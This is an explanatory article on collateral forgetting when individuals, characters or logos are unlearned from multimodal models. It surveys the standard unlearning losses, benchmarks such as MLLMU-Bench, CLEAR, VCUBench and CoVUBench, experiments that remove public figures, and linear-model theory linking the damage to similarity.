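# Collateral forgetting when individuals are unlearned from multimodal models

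## What it means to unlearn a person from a model that reads images

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it no longer reflects some of its training data. In a multimodal model, which handles pictures as well as text, it can mean removing a person, called the target. After the change, the model should neither recognise the target's face nor give out facts about them. Altered models often answer questions about other people less well, and some also get worse at reading pictures or writing sentences. Collateral forgetting is the part of this damage that a correct removal would not have caused. Researchers disagree about what causes it and how much of it can be avoided.

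The demand for such removals comes largely from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and section 1798.105 of the California Consumer Privacy Act let people request the deletion of their personal data. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses both provisions as a guide to what an unlearned model should no longer reveal. *Where Identity Lives* (Ko, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting a database record does not change a model already trained on it. The straightforward remedy is to retrain the model without the person's data. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) calls that computationally prohibitive, and a provider would have to do it again for each new request.

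### From photograph to answer

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, describe the common design, using the open model family LLaVA as their example. A vision encoder g turns the photograph X into lists of numbers, Z = g(X). Each list is a representation, which is a network's encoding of an input at some layer. A projector W converts the lists into the format that the text model uses for words, H = WZ. The language decoder f then passes the converted image and the words of the question through a stack of layers and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It adds one token to the answer and repeats this until the answer is complete.

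To answer a question about the spouse of the person in a photograph of Robin Williams, a model has to get from the pixels to an internal representation of him, and from there to the fact. It does not look up a file on him. Cohen and colleagues call these two steps identification and extraction, and they can fail separately. LLaVA-1.5-7B could name 925 of the celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos in their collection. For those 925, it answered on average 27.6% of factual questions correctly when shown the picture, and 45.3% when given the name instead. The decoder therefore held many facts that the model failed to retrieve from the picture.

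Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, found a shortfall of this sort in 11 of 14 models. In the LLaVA models, they traced it to a usable representation of the entity forming too late, around the middle of the decoder, after the early layers where the text model does much of its recall. Some newer designs do better, and two Gemma 3 models showed no gap. But the problem persists. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tested four open models on questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. For 14% to 21% of the questions, depending on the model, the model recognised the entity but answered correctly only when the question named it.

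Names and faces also take effect at different depths. When Ko and colleagues swapped one or the other in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the name mattered mostly in decoder layers 0 to 5 and the face in layers 7 to 12. An intervention can therefore break one of the connections between a face, a name and a biography but leave another intact. Sun and colleagues saw this with synthetic people when they applied a method that edits only language-side weights to Qwen3-VL-8B. They tested facts that the model could previously recall in both directions, from person to attribute and from attribute to person. After the edit, it succeeded 4% of the time when asked for the person's attribute, but still succeeded 60% of the time when asked whose attribute it was.

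### The task and the standard losses

An unlearning method takes a trained model and a forget set F, which holds the images, questions and answers about the targets. The retain set R holds examples about everyone and everything the model should still know. Many methods use R during unlearning, but for others only F is available.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the strict definition of success, which compares unlearning with a retrained reference, a model trained from the start on R only. Because training involves chance, repeated runs would produce a spread of slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if its results have the same spread, and approximate if the two spreads lie within a chosen tolerance of each other. They want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim at this standard. The field uses the word much more loosely, and most standard methods aim directly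 at the simpler goal of making certain answers less likely.

Each method is defined by its loss, the quantity that training reduces. For an image I, a question x and a correct answer y, the ordinary training loss is −log p(y | I, x), where p(y | I, x) is the probability the current model assigns to y. L(F) and L(R) are the averages of this loss over the sets F and R.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set:

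−L(F)

The correct answers about the target become less and less likely. The formula has no lower bound, because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero, and it includes no term for anyone else.

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, with a weight λ that sets how much retention counts:

−L(F) + λL(R)

A KL penalty ties the model to its former self on the retain set:

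−L(F) + average over R of KL(p₀ ‖ p)

Here p₀ is the original model's distribution over next tokens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the current model's distribution has moved from p₀ and is zero when the two agree. Gradient difference trains the model to answer correctly about retained people, whereas the KL penalty trains it to answer as the original model would have, even where that model was wrong.

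Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces gradient ascent with a bounded version:

(2/β) × average over F of log(1 + (p(y | I, x) / p₀(y | I, x))^β)

This loss cannot fall below zero. Write r for the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original one. NPO pushes the answer down in the same direction as gradient ascent but multiplies the push by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start, r and the multiplier are both 1. With β at 0.9, the value that Liu and colleagues use, an answer that has dropped to a hundredth of its original probability receives about 3% of the initial push. Gradient ascent does not weaken in this way as the answer becomes less likely. Papers differ on which model supplies the denominator of r. Ko and colleagues use the model as it stood before unlearning, while Liu and colleagues use one fine-tuned on the retain set alone, so two results labelled "NPO" may come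 from different procedures.

The remaining standard approach teaches the model a new reply:

L(F′) + L(R)

F′ contains the forget set's images and questions, with "I don't know" in place of the true answers. A variant uses preference training to favour "I don't know" as the response. Yoon and colleagues classify these methods as refusal. The model learns to decline to answer, but it may still have the knowledge. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) treats forgetting and refusal as separate goals and trains for both, on the view that a model that has lost a fact should say it doesn't know rather than invent an answer.

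Researchers often apply these losses through low-rank adapters (LoRA). They freeze each original weight matrix and train only a correction that is added to it. The correction is the product of two much thinner matrices, so training it takes far less memory than training every weight.

### Teaching fictitious people, then removing some

Researchers mostly work with invented people, because building a reference model that never learned about a real celebrity would mean repeating the model's whole training. They usually start by fine-tuning an existing model on the faces and biographies of fictitious people until it can answer questions about them. They then apply an unlearning method to some of those people and question the model about the people removed, the people retained and unrelated subjects. Whatever the model knows about an invented person must have come from the fine-tuning, so the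 reference can be made by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the starting model on only the retained people. However, facts learned this way may not behave like facts from the original training.

MLLMU-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, is the more widely used of two such benchmarks. It has 500 fictitious profiles, with computer-generated faces and biographies that GPT-4o wrote to fit them. One profile describes Lena Forsberg, an environmental scientist born in Stockholm and living in Oslo, and includes her salary, her parents' occupations and a cat named Saffron. Each profile comes with 14 core questions, half asked with the image and half in text only. The forget set is 5%, 10% or 15% of the profiles (25, 50 or 75 people), and the rest form the retain set. A further test set shows the targets in new poses and rephrases the questions, to check that the model has forgotten the person and not just one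 photograph. The benchmark also includes 153 real celebrities. They are left out of both the teaching and the unlearning, so a fall in their scores shows damage to what the model had learned beforehand.

CLEAR (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors. Their biographies and 4,000 question-answer pairs come from TOFU, an earlier text-only benchmark. Dontsov and colleagues gave each author a synthetic face and generated 3,770 captioned images. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors. Two more sets test recognition of 150 real celebrities and general question-answering about pictures. CLEAR also includes a retrained reference model, which its creators call "gold". In *MMUnlearner*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025) found MLLMU-Bench steadier than CLEAR, and they treat results on CLEAR as useful but not decisive.

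Multiple-choice accuracy, one of two measures used in nearly all of this work, is the share of questions on which the model gives its highest probability to the correct option. A model that guesses will still get some questions right. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* that LLaVA-7B scored 25.2% on the forget questions before it had trained on the profiles. Accuracy after a clean removal should therefore be near 25%, and a score near zero would suggest that the model still has the information it needs to avoid the correct answer.

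ROUGE-L compares a written answer with the correct one by their longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall divides the length of this sequence by the length of the correct answer, precision divides it by the length of the model's answer, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If the correct answer is "She works as an environmental scientist in Oslo" and the model writes "She works as a nurse in Oslo", five words match, so recall is 5/8, precision is 5/7 and F1 is 0.67. The score is this high despite the wrong occupation because ROUGE-L measures facts only through their wording. Yoon and colleagues add that a lower score on the forget set is not always better, because a retrained reference would still produce sensible, partly matching sentences, whereas a model that refuses everything would score close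 to zero.

### Which losses count as collateral

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, define collateral forgetting as needless damage to predictions on "non-forget examples that retraining would preserve". For a question q about something outside the forget set, let ℓ₀(q) be the original model's loss, ℓᵤ(q) the unlearned model's and ℓᵣ(q) that of the retrained reference. Collateral forgetting is then the excess

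ℓᵤ(q) − ℓᵣ(q)

and a plain before-and-after drop in performance is

ℓᵤ(q) − ℓ₀(q)

The two measures differ by ℓᵣ(q) − ℓ₀(q), the drop in performance that even a perfect deletion would cause. Suppose the training data mention a retained person's employer only once, in the target's biography, because the two share an office. A model retrained without the target's data would lack this fact too. The before-and-after drop counts the missing fact as damage, even though it is not collateral forgetting.

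Comparing a method with the original model can also hide a shortfall. On CLEAR's combined score for real faces and general picture questions, the original model reaches 0.48 and the retrained reference 0.50, so a method that ends at 0.48 shows no drop but is still slightly below the reference, though a gap that small may be due to chance. Both models score 0.51 on the retained characters, so the choice of baseline makes no difference there. It matters far more for the targets, on which the original model scores 0.35 and the reference 0.19. Gradient ascent overshoots the reference by driving the target score to 0.00, and it also reduces the score on the retained characters to 0.00.

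Some papers use the term differently. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) applies "collateral forgetting" to any loss of performance on the retain set that comes with better forgetting, a definition that requires no retrained model for reference. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measures "collateral degradation" as a fall in ROUGE-L relative to the original model. Liu, Sun and Ko and their colleagues also compare their main results with the model before unlearning. Their figures are evidence of collateral forgetting only if retraining would not have changed what the model knows about the retained people. That is a fair assumption for invented people with unrelated biographies.

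The damage takes different forms, and a method can cause one without the others. The most direct is damage to the model's knowledge of other individuals. When Liu and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 25 people from LLaVA-1.5-7B, multiple-choice accuracy on those people fell from 51.7% to 44.4%. Accuracy on the people the model was supposed to retain fell almost as much, from 46.1% to 39.1%.

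Unlearning can also harm ordinary image understanding. A model that has forgotten who is in a photograph should still be able to give the colour of the person's hair, and Ko and colleagues ask questions of this kind about the targets' own pictures. In *AIM*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that in a fine-tuned model's internal representations, questions about identity cluster by person, while questions about visible features cluster by the type of question. This suggests that a model may be able to lose the first ability and keep the second, but *CUSE* (2026) warns that methods which suppress every token of an answer alike weaken both the model's understanding of the image and its language ability.

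Damage to language is the easiest kind to see. Cai and colleagues examined a model after gradient ascent on an answer that gave a target's birthplace as Copenhagen. The ordinary words had broken down, and the most likely opening was now "This am", but the fragments that spell out the city tended to survive. They track such failures with a gibberish score. In a retain-set example from Liu and colleagues, the model answered "1000000" after gradient ascent when asked about a woman's favourite hobby.

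Broken language can be mistaken for successful forgetting. In the same set of examples, a model treated with gradient difference answered a question about a target's profession with "What is the name of the person?????", and Liu and colleagues marked the target as unlearned. Ko and colleagues guard against this by having a language model judge separately whether an answer is correct and whether it is the right kind of answer, such as a place in reply to "where". Good unlearning lowers only the share of correct answers. In Ko and colleagues' test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, gradient ascent cut correct answers about the targets from 72% to 36%, but it also cut answers of the right kind from 88% to 76%.

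## Who and what is forgotten along with the target

In *AUVIC* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues tested whether removing one well-known face from a model damages its recognition of others. They used LLaVA-1.5, which already recognised many celebrities from its ordinary training, so they did not have to teach it fictitious people first. They chose eight concepts, among them Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Boris Johnson, Taylor Swift and the cartoon character Hello Kitty, and used 30 aligned face images of each. They applied gradient ascent to one concept at a time, always starting from the original model, and tested each altered model on all eight.

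Their measure of damage is a forgetting rate. For a concept c with n images, where ŷₖ is the model's answer to the k-th image,

F(c) = (1/n) × the number of images for which ŷₖ ≠ c

The rate is 0 if the model named c in every image and 1 if it never did. It counts every wrong answer, including any that the model would have given before unlearning. The experiment has no retrained model for comparison, but a model trained without pictures of Trump would almost certainly still recognise Biden, so large losses in recognising other people can count as collateral forgetting.

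When Trump was the target, the model's recall of him (the share of his images it named correctly) fell from 93% to 3%. Recall also dropped to 11% for Biden and 23% for Johnson, but it stayed high for Swift, and Hello Kitty was largely unaffected. The model's captions followed the same pattern. The BLEU score for Trump's captions, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference caption, fell from 0.80 to 0.10, while captions for Swift remained fluent. With about 30 images per person, the difference between Biden and Johnson could be due to chance, but the drops in recall for both are too large to be explained by chance.

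### Appearance or association

Chen and colleagues conclude that concepts which look like the target are the most vulnerable, because their representations overlap with the target's. Their results also fit other explanations. Trump, Biden and Johnson are all older white men who usually wear suits, but they have also all led governments, and they appear in the same news reports and sometimes in the same photographs. Swift differs from Trump in age, sex, dress and profession, and Hello Kitty is not human. Among the people whose results the paper discusses, those who share Trump's profession are also the ones who look somewhat like him. Testing an actor who resembles Trump, or a female politician who often appears in the same reports, would help to separate the effect of appearance from that of profession and shared news coverage.

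In *Single Image Unlearning*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) show that association can matter without resemblance. They used their own method to remove Trump from LLaVA, then showed the model a photograph of him with his family. The model misnamed Trump, as intended, but also misnamed his wife Melania. When they cropped the picture to show only her, the model named her correctly and still identified her as Trump's wife. They attribute the error to the model having used Trump as a clue to the identity of the woman next to him. This is a single example, and the method was not gradient ascent. The error may not be collateral forgetting in the strict sense, since a model that had never learned Trump's face would lack the same clue.

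Work on image generators suggests that visual similarity alone also cannot explain collateral damage. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports an experiment much like the eight-concept one, erasing each concept in turn and measuring the effect on all the others. Erasing one concept affected a second differently than erasing the second affected the first. Resemblance is mutual, so if it were the only cause, erasing Biden should damage the model's knowledge of Trump as much as erasing Trump damages its knowledge of Biden. Something else must contribute, such as how well the model had learned each concept before the erasure.

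The eight-concept experiment also covers only one model and one method, gradient ascent, whose effects depend heavily on how strongly it is applied. When Li and colleagues used it to remove Trump from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, the model's average score on eight general picture-question benchmarks was 9.0, compared with 58 to 61 for three other methods. Most of its answers were blank or consisted of repeated tokens. In the 13-billion-parameter version, gradient ascent left the average at 63.2, level with the other methods. General ability and fluency also got worse with more training steps. A run that left the model's knowledge of Taylor Swift intact might therefore have damaged its knowledge of everyone if it had gone on longer.

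### When every other face goes

In a second model, forgetting spread far beyond the target's lookalikes. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, removed three public figures from Qwen2.5-VL-3B: the football manager Alex Ferguson and the politicians Chris Christie and George Osborne. They then tested the model on seven other men: five politicians (including Shinzō Abe and Viktor Orbán), the football manager Arsène Wenger and the actor Benedict Cumberbatch. Before unlearning, the model named these seven in 80.6% of test images. It named them in none after unlearning with either gradient ascent or gradient difference, which also trains on retained examples.

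Such a complete loss suggests that the model stopped naming people in general, rather than losing seven separate identities. Its average on four general benchmarks was 59.9 both before and after unlearning, rounded to one decimal place. The wording of the question also made a large difference. The figures above are for "What's the name of the person in this image?" When Jia and colleagues instead asked it to identify the person, the gradient-ascent model named the seven men 12.9% of the time. A model treated with NPO went from 3.7% on the first wording to 52.1% on the second. It had kept much of what it needed to recognise these men, even though it rarely named them in response to the first wording.

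The yes-or-no questions do not establish whether the gradient-ascent model still recognized the retained men, because they always offered the correct name. A model that answered yes every time would have scored 100% on those men. Asked whether the person in the picture was, say, Viktor Orbán, the gradient-ascent model answered yes for 97.3% of the retained men's images, but it also answered yes for about 95% of the images of the three men it was supposed to have forgotten.

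### Naming people in group photographs

A photograph of several people is a harder test because the model has to leave out one name and still give the others. Chen and colleagues asked a model that had unlearned Trump through gradient ascent to name everyone in a picture of Trump and Biden. Although the original model had named both men, the altered model named neither, describing one as probably a musician in a leather jacket and the other as a politician or businessman.

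Their benchmark, VCUBench, applies this kind of test systematically to five public figures. For each one, it has pictures of the target alone, of other celebrities alone, and of groups that include the target. It also has group photographs with none of the five. Chen and colleagues discarded pictures that the original LLaVA-1.5 misidentified and attached twenty questions to each of the rest, about who is present, where they are and what is happening, which gave more than 15,000 combinations of image, question and answer.

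Target forgetting is the share of group photographs containing the target in which the model does not name or mention them. Non-target retention is the share of cases in which the model correctly identifies someone else. The table gives these two main scores for Trump as the target, along with perplexity, which is lower when captions read more naturally.

| Method | Target forgetting | Non-target retention | Perplexity |
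|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 84.48% | 30.17% | 16.39 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 85.86% | 26.55% | 8.92 |
| Refusal training | 49.14% | 54.48% | 7.58 |
| Single Image Unlearning | 92.35% | 63.49% | 11.26 |

Since the benchmark keeps only pictures that the original model identified correctly, retention should start close to 100%. Gradient ascent therefore made the model lose about 70% of its correct identifications of other people. The result for Trump is typical. Retention averaged over six targets (one more than the benchmark's description lists) was 30.1% for gradient ascent, 33.0% with the KL penalty and 55.9% for refusal training.

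The KL penalty nearly halved perplexity but did little or nothing to stop the model from forgetting the other people. This is probably because the version tested here compares the model's predictions on clean and altered inputs instead of using a retain set, so nothing in it refers specifically to Biden or anyone else the model should remember.

Refusal training failed to suppress the target reliably and also affected other people. The model trained to say "I don't know" about Trump still named or mentioned him in half of the group photographs, and it failed to identify other people in almost half of the cases. The learned reply evidently spread to people it was never meant for. This damage differs from the breakdown of language under gradient ascent, and a user might easily mistake it for caution.

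Single Image Unlearning, the method by Li and colleagues that had affected Melania Trump, did best of the four. It trains the model on one picture of the target, paired with a false name such as "Jacob Campbell" and a made-up description, rather than training directly against the right answer. It also trains on examples of unrelated knowledge to keep, and uses a KL penalty that leaves out the tokens of the target's name so that it does not reinforce the old name. Even so, the model failed to identify other people in more than a third of cases. Li and colleagues had found almost no side effects, but they had used general benchmarks, which mostly do not test whether a model can identify people. On VCUBench, too, accuracy on science questions with pictures stayed between 61% and 63% for all four methods, regardless of how well the model still recognized faces.

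Chen and colleagues report that their method, which protects selected people during training, beat all four on both scores. But they give retention as a single average, without separating people who look like the target from people who do not. VCUBench is good evidence of how much damage occurs, but it leaves open the same question as the eight-concept experiment.

### Copyrighted characters and logos

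The same problem arises when the target is a cartoon character or logo rather than a real person, which a company may want removed for copyright reasons. Kwon, Yun and Kim (2026) built a benchmark for this case, CoVUBench, in *Erase Persona, Forget Lore*, and *CUSE* has since used it too. To avoid using real copyrighted works, they invented 20 characters and logos with a language model and generated pictures of each in various scenes and forms, including action figures and T-shirt prints. They checked these against trademark databases and with reverse image search. They then taught the material to two models and removed 5% of it. Half of the questions are textual, such as asking for a named character's primary ability, and the other half ask the same thing about "the character shown in the image".

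The retained characters and logos fared much better than the retained people in VCUBench. Before unlearning, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the right keywords almost every time. After gradient ascent, it omitted 82.1% of the keywords about the removed material but still gave 93.6% of those about the retained material. Its phrasing deteriorated more. ROUGE-L on retained material was 50.5, compared with 78.2 after the model's initial training. Refusal training left ROUGE-L at 72.0 and retained keywords at 98.5%, but it removed only 11.3% of the targeted keywords.

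| Method (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | Target keywords omitted | Retained keywords given | ROUGE-L on retained material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 82.1% | 93.6% | 50.5 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 72.1% | 95.1% | 51.6 |
| Gradient difference | 7.5% | 98.5% | 53.8 |
| NPO | 42.5% | 98.1% | 60.9 |
| Refusal training | 11.3% | 98.5% | 72.0 |

Characters may not be safer to remove than people. Kwon and colleagues designed their characters to be varied, so few of them may have had close neighbours, and the model had learned them only recently. The small losses also depended on removing only a small share. When that share rose from 5% to 20%, gradient ascent, its KL version and NPO removed the targets completely, but the keyword score and ROUGE-L on everything retained fell to zero. Gradient difference and refusal training stayed stable at every share because they hardly removed anything.

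Under gradient ascent, with or without the KL penalty, the model lost more of its knowledge of retained characters and logos on questions with a picture than on purely textual ones, even though it forgot the targets less thoroughly on the picture questions. Kwon and colleagues think that these methods mainly cut textual associations and leave the link between the picture and the facts in place. That would account for the incomplete forgetting, but it does not by itself explain the greater loss of retained knowledge.

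NPO also removed about 25 percentage points more of the target keywords for characters than for logos, and it damaged the wording of retained answers more severely for characters. Kwon and colleagues suggest that a character comes with many connected stories and traits, whereas a logo is little more than a picture and a name, so suppressing a character's stories may disturb more of the surrounding language. They did not test this conjecture.

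### Animals, cartoons and statues

If unlearning a face damages whatever the model represents similarly, the harm might extend to things that look human, such as statues, dolls, cartoon people or the faces of apes. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly, by removing a person from a multimodal model and then measuring its recognition of animals, statues or other human-like images separately. The closest evidence is the result for Hello Kitty in the eight-concept experiment, but that is a single, very simple drawing of a cat, so the result is weak evidence about marble busts or realistic portraits.

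The best indirect evidence comes from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and whose vision encoder LLaVA-1.5 uses. In *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, Cai, Tan and Asif (2024) removed celebrities from CLIP, then measured how well it recognised other celebrities and how well it classified ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, many of them animals. With a low learning rate, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on other celebrities from 61.4% to 53.9% but barely changed accuracy on ImageNet, which went from 60.1% to 60.0%. With a learning rate ten times higher, accuracy fell to 24.9% on other celebrities and 35.9% on ImageNet. The greater loss on celebrities need not come from their resemblance to the target, since the ability to tell celebrities apart may be easier to damage. ImageNet accuracy is also an average, so it could hide a loss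 concentrated in a few categories, such as monkeys.

Cai, Tan and Asif also removed ten celebrities from LLaVA-1.5, one at a time, by changing a single layer of the vision encoder. The average score on GQA, a test of ordinary questions about pictures, fell from 61.3 to 60.2. On the perception part of another benchmark, MME, the loss averaged 12.5%, ranging from about 5% for Tom Cruise to 20% for Lady Gaga. Removing a person can therefore also weaken some ordinary visual ability, though these totals do not show which kinds of picture were affected. For artworks and cartoon-style images, there are only a few sample answers, from a model after Taylor Swift was removed. They look unharmed, but there are too few to establish a rate.

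Other studies use cartoons or animals as the targets instead. Li and colleagues removed Hello Kitty and the video-game character Mario. Jia and colleagues removed dogs and elephants from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and retained giraffes, horses, people, guitars and houses. After gradient ascent, the model mentioned the retained subject in 8.1% of its descriptions, down from 95.7%. When the request for a caption was worded differently, it still mentioned the subject 73.9% of the time. Jia and colleagues combine the results for all five retained categories, so readers can't tell whether the model forgot giraffes more than guitars, or how much it forgot people.

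A proper test would also have to define the target. The action figures and T-shirt prints in CoVUBench show the removed character in another form, and a model that has forgotten the character should not recognise those either. Likewise, a waxwork of an unlearned person counts as the target, so failing to name it is successful unlearning. Only statues and drawings of other people, or of nobody in particular, could reveal collateral forgetting.

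## The view that damage follows similarity inside the model

One explanation of collateral forgetting is that the damage spreads to people whose representations inside the model are close to the target's. The model works with these representations rather than comparing faces directly. Unlearning alters weights that the model uses for everyone, so an update that changes its answers about the target may also change its answers about these neighbours. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich prove that this happens in simple models and report the same pattern in image classifiers.

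### One step of gradient ascent

The effect is easiest to see in linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature in a list x by a weight and adding up the results. This sum is the inner product ⟨θ, x⟩, where θ is the list of weights. The inner product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The features here stand in for a representation.

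Let x_f be the target's features and y_f the correct value. The residual r = ⟨θ, x_f⟩ − y_f is the model's error on the target, and the loss is r². The gradient of this loss is 2r·x_f, so one step of gradient ascent with step size η gives the new weights

θ′ = θ + 2ηr·x_f

For a retained point with features x_q, the prediction therefore moves by

⟨θ′, x_q⟩ − ⟨θ, x_q⟩ = 2ηr⟨x_q, x_f⟩

The shift depends on the retained point only through its inner product with the target. Suppose all the vectors have length 1, η is 0.1 and r is 0.5. The prediction for a neighbour whose cosine with the target is 0.9 moves by 0.09, while the prediction for a dissimilar point at cosine 0.1 moves by 0.01. The ratio of the squared shifts is 81 to 1. The neighbour's prediction moves almost as far as the target's own, which moves by 0.1.

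The damage grows with more steps, because each step multiplies the target's residual by 1.2 and so makes the next step larger. After ten steps, the neighbour's prediction has moved by 2.34 and the stranger's by 0.26. The ratio between them has not changed, but the stranger's prediction has now moved almost three times as far as the neighbour's did in the first step. Even when damage follows similarity, it can therefore reach nearly everyone if unlearning runs for too long.

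Dolgova and Stich extend this calculation to collateral forgetting proper, with a retrained model as the reference. They assume that the data follow a linear rule plus random noise of variance σ², and that there are more training examples than features. After T steps of gradient ascent on one target, the expected squared loss on a retained point exceeds that of the retrained model by

⟨x_q, x_f⟩² · c · σ² + a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/n

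where n is the number of training examples and

c = [((1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)^T − 1) / ‖x_f‖²]²

The factor c depends on the step size, the number of steps and the length of the target's vector, but not on the retained point. The inner product is squared because a shift can move a prediction towards or away from its correct value. These gains and losses almost cancel when averaged over the noise, leaving the square of the shift. Retraining without one example out of many barely changes the loss on the others, so almost all of the excess comes from gradient ascent.

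The formula also allows for the one-sided damage seen in image generators. The inner product is the same in both directions, but the targets' residuals and the lengths of their vectors can differ, so damage can follow similarity without being mutual.

### Why training on the retain set is not enough

Random labelling, another common method for classifiers, gives each forget example a new label by chance at every step. Dolgova and Stich analyse it in logistic regression, where ⟨θ, x⟩ is a score called a logit. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. They assume at least as many features as training examples and a model that fits all its training data exactly. Without weight decay, a setting that gradually shrinks the weights, the logit of a retained training example departs from the retrained model's by

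the sum over forget examples i of αᵢ × (the change in the logit of example i)

The coefficients αᵢ come from projecting x_q onto the span of the forget set. The span contains every vector that scaling and adding the forget examples can produce, and the projection is the point in it closest to x_q. If a retained example is at right angles to the span, its logit does not change. With one target and vectors of length 1, the coefficient is the cosine between the target and the retained example. If random labels lower the target's logit from 4 to 1, the logit of a retained example at cosine 0.9 falls by 2.7, and that of one at cosine 0.1 falls by 0.3.

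A larger and more varied forget set spans more directions, so unlearning it affects more retained examples. This may partly explain why removing 20% of the characters and logos in CoVUBench did much more harm than removing 5%. Running random labelling for longer does not bring the model closer to a retrained one. With weight decay, the average logit drifts to 0 for every input, so the model's predictions end up no better than chance.

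The obvious remedy is to train on the retain set during unlearning. Dolgova and Stich prove that with the full retain set and weight decay reduced towards zero, the model's outputs come to match the retrained model's on every retained training example. But they may not match on new inputs near the target.

A small example shows why. Suppose the only retained photograph has features (1, 0) and a correct logit of 2, and the target's photograph has features (0.8, 0.6). The smallest weights that fit the retained photograph are (2, 0), so a retrained model gives the target a logit of 1.6, even though it was never trained on the target. Unlearning with random labels while training on the retain set keeps the retained photograph's logit at 2 but forces the target's to 0, which requires weights of about (2, −2.67). For a new photograph halfway between the two, with features (0.9, 0.3), the retrained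 model gives a logit of 1.8, or a probability of 86%, while the unlearned model gives 1.0, or 73%. The damage therefore appears on the new photograph but not on the one used in training.

Retain-set training also changes which neighbours are most at risk. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derive the gap between unlearning and retraining in linear regression for several standard methods. For plain gradient ascent, it depends on ordinary inner products. For gradient difference, which includes a retain loss, it depends on

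⟨x_q, H⁻¹x_f⟩

where the matrix H records how much the retained data vary in each direction, plus a small constant. Plentiful retained data hold the model in place along common directions, but it can still move easily along rare ones. Suppose H is 1 for a common feature and 0.1 for a rare one, and the target has both features equally. Two retained people, one with only the common feature and one with only the rare feature, have the same cosine with the target. Yet gradient difference shifts the prediction for the second person ten times as far. If faces behaved this way, the people most at risk would be those who share something unusual with the target.

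Zhao and colleagues also show that the damage is avoidable in this setting. A Newton step, which uses H to calculate where retraining would end up, reaches the retrained model exactly in linear regression. Similarity therefore determines where a badly chosen update does damage, but it does not make the damage inevitable. In large models, calculating and inverting H usually takes too much compute.

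### Using the neighbours to guess what retraining would give

Dolgova and Stich attribute the damage to target mismatch, in which unlearning methods train the model to give answers on the forget set that a model retrained without that set would not give. Gradient ascent pushes the model away from the correct answer without limit, and random labelling pushes it towards random guessing. A model retrained without half the couch photographs would still learn what a couch looks like from the other half, and would recognise many of the missing ones. An update that stops the model from recognising the deleted couches conflicts with what it learned from the retained ones, and harms its performance on them through the directions the two groups share.

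The ideal substitute answers would be the retrained model's predictions, but obtaining them requires the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. Dolgova and Stich's method, Local Teacher Distillation, estimates them from similar retained examples. It averages the original model's representations of the forget examples, taken from the layer before the output, and picks the retained examples with the highest cosine similarity to this average. It then trains a small new network, the teacher, only on these retained examples and their correct labels. The teacher classifies the forget examples, and its three highest probabilities for each one, rescaled to sum to 1, become the substitute answer. Finally, the method trains the original model on these answers and the whole retain set together.

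Close neighbours are more useful because they account for more of the target's representation. With one target and one neighbour, the bound on the remaining error is proportional to √(1 − cos²), which is 0.44 for a neighbour at cosine 0.9 and 0.99 for one at 0.1. To decide how many neighbours to use, Dolgova and Stich apply a single step of gradient ascent to a copy of the model and see how far the loss of accuracy extends. In their main experiment, this led them to use 1,000 images, roughly those with a similarity above 0.75.

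### Digits and couches

Their first experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They removed every 9 from a trained classifier, using either 120 steps of gradient ascent or 300 steps of random labelling, and compared its accuracy on the other nine digits with that of a retrained model. Over ten repeats of each method, the digits whose representations were closer to those of the 9s tended to lose more accuracy under both methods.

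The main experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Dolgova and Stich deleted half of the couch images from the training data of a ResNet-56, a standard image classifier. A good unlearning method should match the retrained model in the first row of the table. Influence unlearning, one of the methods they compared, directly estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted data. The figures are average accuracies over five runs.

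| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 99.9% | 99.7% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 68.6% | 31.0% |
| Random labelling | 94.6% | 88.2% | 73.2% | 50.2% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 70.6% | 32.0% |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 99.4% | 97.4% | 53.4% | 43.0% |

Gradient ascent falls only 1.3 points short of the retrained model across all retained images, but 33.1 points short on the retained couches. After gradient ascent, the model recognised the retained couches slightly less often than the deleted ones. Influence unlearning has the same weakness. Local Teacher Distillation comes within about 2 points of the retrained model on retained couches and is also the closest to it on deleted ones.

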